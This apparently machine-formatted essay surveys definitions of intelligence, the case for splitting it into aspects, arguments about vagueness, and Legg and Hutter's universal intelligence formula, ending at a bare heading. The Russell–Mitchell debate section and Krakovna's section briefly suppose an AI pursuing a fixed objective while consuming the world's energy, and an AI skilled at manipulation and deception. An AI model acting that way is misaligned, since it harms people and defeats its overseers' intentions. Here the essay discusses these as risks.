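# Defining and separately measuring the aspects of intelligence

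## Definitions of intelligence and what a decomposition must do

Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists use the word "intelligence" for people, animals and machines, usually to mean some ability to learn, reason, solve problems or reach goals. Researchers have tested intelligence for more than a century without agreeing on a definition. A common response is to call the word vague and split intelligence into aspects, which are candidate parts that a system could each have to a high or low degree. A decomposition is a list of aspects meant to cover intelligence, with an account of how they relate.

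Comparing four very different systems shows the appeal of splitting intelligence into separate aspects. A good chess program beats any human player but can only play chess. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects, and crows and their relatives seem to solve problems about as well as chimpanzees, according to the review *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025). A bacterium does none of these things, but given sugar and a few salts, it makes a complete copy of itself. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, answers questions on law, chemistry and poetry in a single conversation.

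The chess program ranks first of the four by skill at a single hard task, and the language model ranks first by range of tasks. The crow has the best claim to first place if choosing what to pursue counts, since programmers gave the chess program its aim of winning. The bacterium is best at copying itself. It also uses the least energy but does the least with it, so ranking by efficiency requires deciding which quantity to divide by which.

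### A century of expert definitions

In 1921 the editors of the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked fourteen American psychologists what intelligence is and how to measure it. They got fourteen different answers, "each one scarcely resembling any of the others", as Arthur Jensen put it in *The g Factor* (1998). Lewis Terman defined it as the power to think abstractly, Herbert Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and others as the ability to learn or to adjust to one's surroundings. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist who had not taken part, read the results and called intelligence "a word with so many meanings that finally it has none".

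Jensen dismisses most of the fourteen as mere verbalisms, but Edward Thorndike's contribution bears directly on whether intelligence has parts. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement* (1921), Thorndike guessed that people sorting human behaviour into intellect, character, skill and taste would agree in about ninety per cent of cases, but very seldom if they had to make the division absolute. He also believed that intellect has varieties, though he distrusted sharp borders between them. He expected that the child who is best of a thousand at mental multiplication would not be the best at verbal puzzles, even if all thousand had had identical training.

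Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with a new group of experts (twenty-five by Jensen's count, twenty-four according to an EBSCO reference article). The two editors compared the answers with those of 1921 and concluded that "substantial disagreement on a single definition still abounds". Sternberg and Kaufman (1998) report in *Human Abilities* that the ability to learn and the ability to adapt to the environment were prominent both times, and that the experts of 1986 added metacognition, the understanding and control of one's own thinking. They also describe how much conceptions of intelligence differ between cultures. In Zimbabwe, for example, the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, particularly in social relationships.

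Experts appear to agree much more when they are given a checklist. For *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* (1987), Snyderman and Rothman sent a questionnaire to 1,020 social scientists and educators in 1984, and 661 returned it. The questionnaire listed thirteen descriptions of behaviour and asked which were important elements of intelligence.

| Element | Share of experts who ticked it |
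|---|---|
| Abstract thinking or reasoning | 99.3% |
| Problem-solving ability | 97.7% |
| Capacity to acquire knowledge | 96% |
| Adaptation to one's environment | 77.2% |
| Mental speed | 71.7% |
| Creativity | 59.6% |
| Goal-directedness | 24% |

The same experts split 53% to 39.5% on whether psychologists and educators have a consensus about which behaviours count as intelligent. In *Expert Survey*, a much smaller follow-up by Rindermann, Coyle and Becker (2013), the 228 participants split 54 to 46 on whether "intelligence" and "cognitive ability" differ. These results fit Thorndike's guess rather well: experts agree on the central examples but disagree about where the borders lie. A decomposition has to draw borders, so the near-unanimity at the top of the table is of limited help.

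Psychologists' closest thing to a shared definition of intelligence is a statement that 52 experts signed in the 1990s. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* describes agreement with this definition as widespread but not unanimous. The phrase "among other things" is awkward in a definition because it leaves the list open.

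Jensen proposed dropping the word "intelligence" when comparing people and studying specific abilities instead, which can be defined by objective tests. He kept the word for comparisons between species, to name the whole class of processes (perception, learning, memory, problem solving) through which an organism's nervous system adapts it to its environment. James Flynn, another intelligence researcher, thought this was a mistake. In an exchange with two colleagues, *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016), he replied that intelligence needs defining on two levels, and that scientific theories do need measurable concepts so that researchers can check whether scores predict things like success at school.

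### Definitions that cover machines

Jensen's rule can't be applied to a chess program, which has no nervous system. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, wanted a definition that would apply to any system. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, relates to success at some objective, and depends on adapting to different objectives and environments. Their own definition, built from these features, is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

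They argue that many of the definitions, "suitably interpreted", have the same meaning, but this depends heavily on the interpretation. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the 18 definitions from AI researchers and in only two of the 35 from psychologists. Three quarters of Snyderman and Rothman's experts did not tick goal-directedness. Some of this gap is probably verbal, since a psychologist may take "goal-directedness" to mean a character trait like ambition, and "problem solving" already implies a goal. Still, the synthesis is much closer to the AI researchers' definitions than to the psychologists'.

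No definition of intelligence proposed in AI has wide agreement, and most are impractical to test, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, also conflict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the same system counts as AGI under one definition and fails under another. When a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early language model in 2023, critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence, which more test results could not have decided.

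The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, tried to write one definition for both fields. They object that the statement with 52 signatories merely gives examples of intelligence, and that Legg and Hutter do not require the goals to be new to the system. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual and cognitive processes. Their definition of machine intelligence is the same, except that computational algorithms replace those processes. Much as Flynn wanted, they pair each abstract definition with a practical one, which is the capacity to complete a novel standardized task whose answers can be scored against an agreed, objective standard.

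The definition depends mainly on novelty, and Gignac and Szodorai give a good example of why. An ordinary adult can repeat back about seven digits. Two college students practised for roughly 250 hours and reached 68 and 82. In later research, training on digits did not even improve memory for letters. Gignac and Szodorai call such results expertise, and they judged in 2024 that the AI systems of the time, often trained on the content of their tests, showed achievement and perhaps expertise more than intelligence. Whether a task is novel depends on what the examinee has done before. This makes the definition hard to apply to a language model, because a tester has to know what was in an enormous body of training text.

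*A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* claims that almost all definitions of intelligence agree on adaptation to the environment. Gignac and Szodorai also reject this theme. They answer that skin adapts to sunlight by tanning and that birds migrate partly by instinct, so adaptation does not always require intelligence. Their objection seems right, since so many definitions can agree on adaptation partly because it excludes so little.

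Paul Rosenbloom, a computer scientist, suspects that the definitions describe more than one thing. In *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings* (2026), he sorts them into three kinds and looks for the essence of each, meaning what everyone could accept as necessary. Immediate intelligence concerns only the here and now, and its essence is rationality. Cumulative intelligence adds lifelong improvement through learning. Full-spectrum intelligence adds many more features, including self-awareness, generality across problems, feelings, purposefulness, language and collaboration. He tentatively offers adaptivity as the essence of all three, so the suntan objection may apply to him as well. He reached these essences from existing definitions and his own judgement, and grants that formally consulting other researchers would be better in the long run.

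His division helps explain why people sometimes talk past each other about intelligence. A chess program that never changes after its release can do very well on immediate intelligence but has no cumulative intelligence, so two people who disagree about whether it is intelligent may both be right. But the three kinds are not separate things to measure, because each contains the one before it. A score for cumulative intelligence would already include immediate intelligence.

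### Measuring something nobody can see

Intelligence is a construct, a property that one infers from behaviour or test results without observing it directly. Fitness, anxiety and self-esteem are also constructs. A doctor cannot see how fit her patients are, but she can measure how far each one runs in twelve minutes and how many flights of stairs each one climbs before stopping. These measurements are indicators, observable results that she takes as evidence about their fitness.

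If patients who run far also tend to climb many flights, the two indicators correlate. A correlation coefficient expresses this as a number between −1 and +1, where +1 means that the two rise together in an exact straight line and 0 means no such tendency. To explain the correlation, a statistician may posit a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences both results. In the simplest model every patient has one value F for fitness, and each indicator is

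x = λF + e

where λ, the loading, is the strength of the link and e is everything else that affects that result, such as sore knees. Put all the quantities on a standard scale, assume that the e's have nothing to do with F or with one another, and the model predicts that two indicators correlate at the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 for running and 0.7 for stairs, the correlation should be 0.56. Finding 0.56 would not prove that F is fitness, because in a group of mixed ages F might largely be youth.

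That doubt is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A test can give consistent results without being valid for a given use. For example, a tape measure gives the same height for a patient every time, but it doesn't measure fitness. *Measuring the menu, not the food* summarises a 1955 proposal by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl that a construct gets its meaning from "the laws in which it occurs". Fitness should rise with training and fall after a month in bed, so a fitness test is more credible if its scores do the same. *Primacy of theory?* contrasts this view with the realist view of Denny Borsboom and colleagues that a test can only measure an attribute that exists. On Cronbach and Meehl's view, an aspect of intelligence can be justified by its pattern of relations to other things, while a realist also wants grounds for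 thinking that the aspect exists.

The doctor could avoid all this by defining fitness as the distance run in twelve minutes. That would be an operational definition, which fixes a term's meaning by the procedure for measuring it. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in the same way when he said that it is what intelligence tests measure.

### What a decomposition must supply

Suppose the doctor now splits fitness into endurance, strength and flexibility. The split must meet four requirements, which also apply to any split of intelligence.

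A researcher who wants to measure the aspects of intelligence separately needs a definition of each one, clear enough that two people would sort the same cases in the same way. "Strength" comes close to this standard, but "purposefulness", on Rosenbloom's full-spectrum list, would need much more work. She also needs a measure of each aspect, with some evidence of its construct validity. Defining an aspect does not provide a way to measure it. Most of the experts Snyderman and Rothman surveyed selected creativity as an element of intelligence, and 88% of those who did thought that the usual intelligence tests fail to measure it adequately.

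Then she must show that the aspects differ. Marathon runners who cannot lift much and weightlifters who cannot run far are good evidence that endurance and strength are two things. Thorndike's champion multiplier, who is not the champion at verbal puzzles, is the same kind of evidence for intellect. Psychologists call this discriminant validity, meaning evidence that tests of two constructs do not merely measure the same thing. The tests can be correlated and still measure different things, unless the correlation is so high that, after allowing for measurement error, nothing distinguishes them.

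Finally, she needs some reason to think the list is complete, which is the hardest of the four to show. A patient with poor balance may already have spotted a gap in hers. Snyderman and Rothman left space for experts to write in missing elements, and no more than 2% of them added any one element. This is some evidence of completeness, but a printed list also influences what its readers think to add, and these experts were thinking of human beings.

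Four candidate aspects are the subject of what follows. They do not come from a single theory, and each has its own literature.

- Completing goals is the ability to bring about a specified outcome, whoever specified it.
- Creating goals is the ability to settle on what to pursue in the first place.
- Self-replication is the making of copies of oneself that can make further copies in turn.
- Using resources efficiently is getting more done with a given amount of time, energy, computation or data.

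They appear very unevenly in Legg and Hutter's collection. Completing goals is close to the definition Legg and Hutter adopted. Creating goals is only hinted at, though *Intelligence and Creativity* finds it in the statement with 52 signatories because it takes "figuring out what to do" to mean setting goals. A few entries mention resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as using limited resources optimally to achieve goals, and the AI researcher Pei Wang defines it as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Reproduction appears in none of the 71 definitions.

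## Vagueness, ambiguity and dispute over the word

People who want to split intelligence into aspects often start by complaining that the word is vague. They may mean that "intelligent" has no sharp cut-off, that no fixed set of conditions governs its use, that it has several meanings, or that people disagree about what counts as intelligent. An ant colony and a sleeping person are useful test cases because people hesitate to call either intelligent, but for different reasons.

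### Four complaints

"Tall" is the standard example of a word without a sharp cut-off. A man 180 cm in height is a borderline case, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, no amount of investigation can settle whether he is tall. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, models the uncertainty with a threshold that follows a bell curve with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that a man counts as tall is the chance that the threshold lies below his height, which is 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm.

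"Intelligent" is vague in this way too. Suppose an ant colony finds the shortest path to food in six mazes out of ten. Nobody can say whether six is enough for intelligence, but the colony does better than another colony that finds it in three.

The maze example assumes that solving mazes is what counts as intelligence, but often nobody has settled which features count, or how many of them a thing needs. The philosopher William Alston's example was "religion". Catholicism is clearly a religion, but *The fuzzy brain* (Haueis, 2012) notes that the Quaker movement and communism are borderline cases because each has some of the typical features and lacks others. Alston called this combinatory vagueness, and it is closely related to what Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblance. Board games, ball games and card games need not share any one feature that makes them all games, much as relatives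 can look alike without all having the same nose.

An ant colony is a hard case of this kind. It solves problems and adapts to its surroundings, but it does not reason abstractly and has no single brain. Learning more about ants would not settle which of these facts should determine whether a colony counts as intelligent.

Whether a sleeping person is intelligent is a much easier puzzle, because "intelligent" has two meanings here and a speaker can settle the question by saying which one he intends. A sleeping physicist is intelligent if the word describes what someone is able to do, but not if it describes what someone is doing now. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about "child", which can mean anyone's offspring or only a young person. A speaker can choose either meaning, but he cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, because the language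 doesn't set an exact age.

Combinatory vagueness and ambiguity are easy to confuse because both give a word more than one interpretation. Haueis separates them by asking whether the interpretations share a core of clear cases. The two meanings of "bank" share none, so the word is ambiguous. Nearly every definition of intelligence covers a healthy adult who reasons well and learns quickly, so most disagreement about the word looks more like combinatory vagueness, as with "religion", than ambiguity.

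The remaining complaint is that calling something intelligent usually praises it, so people can agree on all the facts about a thing and still disagree about whether it deserves the praise. Two biologists might agree on everything ants do, yet one calls the colony intelligent because he admires its results, and the other refuses because no ant understands what the colony is doing.

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, invented a sport to explain disputes like this. Each team bowls in its own style, with one relying on speed and others on direction or spin. There are no points or judges, and "the champions" are whichever team plays the game best. Every team's supporters call their own side the champions, or at least "the true champions", and can give respectable reasons. They may agree on how fast and how straight everyone bowls, so measuring the bowling more carefully would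 not settle the dispute. Gallie's real examples include art and democracy. Some people take democracy to be mainly the power to remove a government, others equal access to office, and others active participation in political life.

Gallie lists five conditions that define a concept of this kind:

- The word credits someone with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank the parts differently.
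- What counts as achieving it can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

"Intelligence" meets these conditions fairly well. But Gallie adds two more, to separate a contested concept from a muddle in which people use one word for different things. All sides must accept the authority of an original example that they are trying to live up to, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or improve on its achievement. "Intelligence" meets these two less well. Human beings are the obvious original example, but a researcher who wants a definition that covers every possible machine has little reason to defer to them. Some of the dispute over intelligence may therefore be a muddle that better labels could clear up.

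Gallie's thesis is itself disputed. Pennanen (2021), in a dissertation also titled *Essentially Contested Concepts*, blames the thesis's obscurity for its diverging interpretations. Philosophers have a more modest term, "thick concept", for a concept that both describes and evaluates. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that intelligence is a thick concept, like health and well-being, and that nobody agrees on its definition because values conflict. The second claim seems too strong, because some reasons for choosing a definition concern evidence. Gignac and Szodorai, for instance, require a novel goal because practice can raise a memory score far beyond what it normally indicates.

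### The argument from vagueness

Someone who thinks that talk of greater and lesser intelligence is meaningless might argue as follows.

1. The term "intelligence" is vague.
2. What is vague cannot be measured.
3. So claims that one system is more or less intelligent than another are empty.

The argument is valid only if "vague" means the same thing in both premises. All four complaints give some support to the first premise, but they differ widely in how much they support the second.

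| Complaint | Does it apply to "intelligence"? | Does it block measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| No sharp cut-off | Yes | No |
| No fixed conditions | Yes | It leaves some comparisons without an answer |
| Several meanings | In part | Only until the speaker picks one |
| Dispute over values | Yes | It blocks agreement on what to measure |

The missing cut-off is the easiest complaint to establish but the least useful to the sceptic, whose conclusion is about which system is *more* intelligent. That comparison doesn't need a cut-off. "Tall" has no cut-off either, yet height can be measured to the nearest centimetre. "Obese" is also vague, and doctors assess it with the body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A man 1.75 metres tall has an index of 29.4 at 90 kg and 31.0 at 95 kg. The usual cut-off for obesity is 30, and someone could reasonably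 object to it, but not to the claim that his index is higher at 95 kg.

The ancient paradox of the heap affects a huge number of ordinary words, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* observes, we use these words successfully all the time. If a million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain is a heap. A sceptic might apply the same reasoning to a person's neurons, removing them one at a time, and conclude that someone with a single neuron is intelligent. But even though "heap" is vague, we can count the grains exactly at every step.

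Combinatory vagueness gives the second premise more support. Suppose people disagree about whether memory, reasoning and social insight all belong to intelligence, and how much each one matters. If one system is better than another at all three, it ranks higher whatever weights they use. If it is better at two and worse at the third, the ranking depends on the weights, and combining the scores is a separate problem. More precise tests would not settle the disagreement. Haueis makes this point about "functional connectivity", a term that brain researchers apply to several kinds of correlation between distant parts of the brain. However precisely they measure each kind, they still have to decide which ones the term should cover.

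Ambiguity delays measurement but does not prevent it. Whether the sleeping physicist is more intelligent than a waking toddler can be tested once the person asking says which meaning of "intelligent" they intend.

The dispute over values is probably the sceptic's strongest argument. Gallie contrasts contested concepts with scientific hypotheses, which can compete fruitfully because scientists have accepted methods for deciding between them. A contested concept, he says, never suffers a "definite or judicial knock-out". If intelligence is contested in this way, no experiment can show which test measures real intelligence. But anyone can still state a standard and measure against it. For example, the supporters of the fast bowlers and of the straight bowlers will get the same reading from a speed gun.

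Even if intelligence could not be measured at all, claims about it could still be informative. Suppose a listener knows that a stranger is equally likely to be 175 cm or 185 cm in height, and then hears that he is tall. By the figures above from Égré's model, a speaker would call a 185 cm man tall 84% of the time and a 175 cm man tall 16% of the time. Her confidence that the stranger is 185 cm should therefore rise from 50% to 84%, even without an agreed cut-off for "tall".

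So the argument fails as it stands, but the weaker claim that some comparisons of intelligence have no answer until someone chooses what to count still holds. According to FHI's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, thinks the classic arguments for catastrophic AI accidents often rely on fuzzy, abstract concepts such as general intelligence, and that it isn't clear we should treat these arguments as strong evidence. This is a much better use of the complaint about vagueness, because an argument with many steps can go wrong if a fuzzy word changes meaning between them, even when each step sounds true by itself.

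### Does intelligence have a scale?

Scott Alexander defends the word "intelligence" in the Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He describes concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. These claims are nearly always true or false together, so using a single word for them saves time. But between Tyson and the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, one might box better and the other lift more, and insisting that one of them is objectively stronger would take the word too far. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

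Alexander also says that he would be wrong, and "strength" would be a worthless concept, if arm strength did not correlate with grip strength and neither correlated with winning fights. For intelligence, he cites a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test. This is almost as high as the correlation of 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. He admits that some of the links are weak. For example, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which is high but not extraordinary.

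This answers the complaint about fixed conditions rather well, because a bundle doesn't need a list of necessary members. It works less well for very different systems. The figure of 0.72 describes people who sat a particular exam, and people are all built in much the same way. A chess program is world-class at chess and can do nothing else, so skills that go together in humans don't go together in it. Alexander extends the claim to animals and language models (GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both halves of the SAT), but he allows for specialists such as birds, which navigate by instinct. His argument also doesn't address values. A correlation can show that verbal and mathematical skill go together, but not whether the bundle should include tact.

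In *general intelligence is not that definite*, Kaarel, who writes about AI safety, thinks that hoping for a complete account of intelligence is like hoping to "solve" mathematics or to conceive of the ultimate technology, because thinkers keep inventing new ways to think, such as languages, mathematical concepts and the scientific method. He thinks even a full specification of humanity today would not give us an understanding of intelligence, just as knowing where all the atoms were when life began would not tell us what evolution would produce billions of years later. He also sees no principled line between systems that have general intelligence and those that lack it. His short answer to how thinking works is that "one finds good components for thinking, and puts them to use", but he adds that finding good components is itself endlessly rich.

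If Kaarel is right, no list of the aspects of intelligence will ever be complete, and completeness was already the hardest thing to show about a decomposition. This is less of a problem for measurement, since mathematics is also open-ended and a professor still plainly knows more of it than a schoolchild. Kaarel himself accepts loose talk of a scale of intelligence, at least as an improvement on treating intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. He also admits some discomfort with his picture of countless unrelated thinking tools, because it has trouble explaining the apparent unity in being good at things.

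In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane says that intelligence has no hidden nature for science to discover, because the concept is evaluative, like "moral" or "rational". People can think intelligently or unintelligently, just as they can act well or badly. Someone who is poor at logic may be very good at understanding other people, and we call that intelligence too. He considers restricting the word to what IQ tests measure merely a narrow stipulation. He concludes that no single scale could rank people, machines and animals, and that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

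Crane is probably right that no single scale ranks everything, but his conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow. A machine that outperformed every human at every cognitive task, including understanding other people, would come out ahead whichever tasks one valued most, so we could compare it with humans without a single scale, as with Tyson and the grandmother. An evaluative concept can also be measurable. "Healthy" is evaluative, and doctors learn a great deal from measuring blood pressure. Crane accepts that there is a real question about what human cognitive capacities are, so researchers still have plenty to measure.

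### The debate between Russell and Mitchell

A public debate shows how the different complaints can get mixed up. CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) records a February 2021 debate between the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on whether trying to build "true AI" is among today's greatest threats to humanity's survival. Russell said it is, because he worried about a machine that pursues one fixed objective and treats everything else as unimportant. The CCC Blog reports that he compared this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his family.

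Mitchell replied that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when our instructions are incomplete. In her view, a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, and nobody should call it superhumanly intelligent. She also held that we are far from understanding what intelligence is, partly because it includes things like common sense.

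Part of this is ambiguity. Russell used "intelligent" to mean able to reach all sorts of goals, while Mitchell's use also required understanding what people want. Separate names for the two would have helped, but they would not have settled the factual question of whether a machine could have a great deal of that power without understanding what people want. Mitchell's argument also needs a further step, because someone can understand what people want without trying to give it to them, as swindlers often do.

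Calling something intelligent can also be a value judgement. People who speak of "truly intelligent" machines or "true AI" resemble Gallie's supporters, who insist that their team are the true champions. As Mitchell uses the word, a machine that ruins the world by misreading a request is not intelligent. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but the machine would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it intelligent.

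### Replacing "intelligence" with "capability"

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, proposes avoiding such arguments by using terms like "superhuman capabilities" in discussions of catastrophic risk (*When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence*, 2023). She argues that "intelligence" makes people think of consciousness and human-like emotion, which a machine doesn't need to be dangerous. The word also brings mathematics to mind more readily than politics or manipulation, although skill at manipulation may be the greater danger. And when a machine does something impressive, people can always reply that it isn't true intelligence. Krakovna doesn't want to ban the word elsewhere, since some researchers are trying to find out what intelligence or understanding is.

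The change would have improved the debate. Mitchell could not easily have described a machine that can burn up the universe's energy as incapable, but she could have said that it lacks one particular capability, working out what people mean. The two of them could then have discussed whether so powerful a machine is likely to lack it.

Talking about separate capabilities instead of "intelligence" also has drawbacks. Readers of Krakovna's post pointed out that it can lead people to ask why anyone would build a machine that is good at deception, as if developers could simply leave that capability out. The word "intelligence" at least suggests that such abilities tend to arrive together. The strength of a robot's arm is also a capability, so excluding it requires the narrower term "cognitive capability" and a definition of "cognitive".

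A more serious problem is that one of the definitions of general capability that Krakovna offers is Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence applied to a different term. It is still unclear how wide the range of environments should be and which goals matter. "Highly capable" also has no sharp cut-off. "Capable" is even ambiguous in the same way as in the sleeping physicist example, because a language model may fail a task when a user asks for it plainly and succeed with better instructions or more computing time.

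Changing the wording does not remove value choices either. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a system's ability to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this ranks paid work above other kinds. A team that proposed levels of AGI left physical tasks out of its framework, whereas Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a test in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee. A system could meet one of these standards and fail another, and choosing between them means deciding which abilities are worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not regard such choices as a flaw, as long as people make them openly.

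The substitution works best when the capability is narrow. The question "Can this model find a working attack on this version of this program within an hour?" has almost none of the four problems, and two testers would probably agree on the answer. But they would learn little from it about what else the model can do. To make a general claim, a tester needs either evidence that success at one task predicts success at others or a decision about which tasks to include, just as she would if she had kept the word "intelligence".

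## Completing goals

Completing a goal counts towards this aspect of intelligence no matter who set the goal. A cat that catches a mouse completes its own goal, a chess program that wins a game completes one its programmers gave it, and a builder who finishes a house completes one a client set.

How well a system achieves its own goals is a poor guide to its ability, because some goals are very easy. A man who only wants to sit in his garden can succeed every day. If a rock had the goal of staying where it is, it would do better than any human, since people have to move to eat. Giving every system the same goal makes the comparison fairer, but then each system has to find out what the goal is and be willing to pursue it. For example, a cat that ignores the command to sit may not understand it or may not care.

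Success at one goal is also weak evidence of success at others. Legg and Hutter's definition requires the ability to achieve many kinds of goals, not only the agent's own, so the rock does very badly by it.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their verbal definition into a formula. At each step, an agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule for observations and rewards.

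In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if she is right. Her guesses are the actions, how the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, she should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, a good player will notice after a while and change her guess.

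The formula represents goals as rewards. Nobody can explain a task to a rat, so experimenters give it food when it does the right thing, and Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that a machine understands language either. In a narrow sense, all their agents share the goal of collecting reward. In a broader sense, the goal varies, because one environment may reward winning a game and another solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter admit that this makes results harder to interpret, because an agent with a low score may have been unable to do the task or never have worked out what it was.

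The formula also needs a score for each environment, and this depends on how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has 90 and the second has 36. Their totals are equal at turn 640, after which the explorer leads. Legg and Hutter avoid picking a cut-off or a discount rate by including only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. The agent's score in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there.

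V favours planning, even though the formula has no separate term for it. In another example, the agent is at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting in turn k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives none, and sliding down in turn k, after climbing in the turn before, gives 2^(−k). An agent that rests for the first two turns receives 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.047, while one that climbs and then slides receives 1/4. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will rest.

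There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight in the total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well, but its next value is 58. On ordinary intelligence tests, 10 is the right answer, so these tests already reward using Occam's razor.

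To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it. A long string of random coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the string itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is then

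Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Σ means adding up over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward stays within 1.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, has a very low Υ. It gets a lot of reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation and acts at random 10% of the time. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

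### How the choice of programming language changes the ranking

A toy version with three environments shows how the weights work. Agent A gets the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the other two, while Agent B gets the reverse.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

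A's total is 0.25 and B's is 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.156. A is therefore more intelligent by this measure, even though B did perfectly in two of the three environments.

But the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Suppose that on a different reference machine the three environments have K of 5, 3 and 2 bits. Then A gets 1/32, or about 0.031, and B gets 1/8 + 1/4 = 0.375, so their ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

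The choice of machine hardly matters for many purposes, but it matters much more for Υ. Any universal computer can simulate any other by running a translation program, so changing machines alters K by no more than the length of the translator. A few hundred bits are trivial for a string whose K is in the billions, but in the formula for Υ, c extra bits divide a weight by 2^c. In the toy example, a difference of three bits, or a factor of eight, reversed the result.

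Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, but said that nobody had found an elegant solution. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer can run, however stupid, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as you like.

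For example, an agent that never does anything can get a nearly perfect score on some reference machines. We can design a machine whose short programs nearly all describe environments that reward the agent for doing nothing and permanently stop rewarding it once it does anything. Every other environment still has a program, but a very long one, so its weight is tiny. Leike and Hutter also showed that a version of AIXI designed for one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

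Nobody would pick such a contrived machine in practice, so the formula may still work for some uses. But the result undermines the hope that mathematics alone can settle which environments count most. Someone still has to decide which reference machines are reasonable, much as IQ test designers have to decide how much vocabulary should count.

The formula also has a practical problem, because no program can calculate K for every string. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large random sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also accounts for running time. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo developed a similar test, the C-Test. One of its questions, which has a complexity of 12, asks for the next letter after a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the sequence a, z, y, x alternates with a, c, e, g. Legg and Hutter call people's results on the test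 intuitively reasonable, but they object that the examinee only has to spot patterns and never has to act.

### Optimisation power

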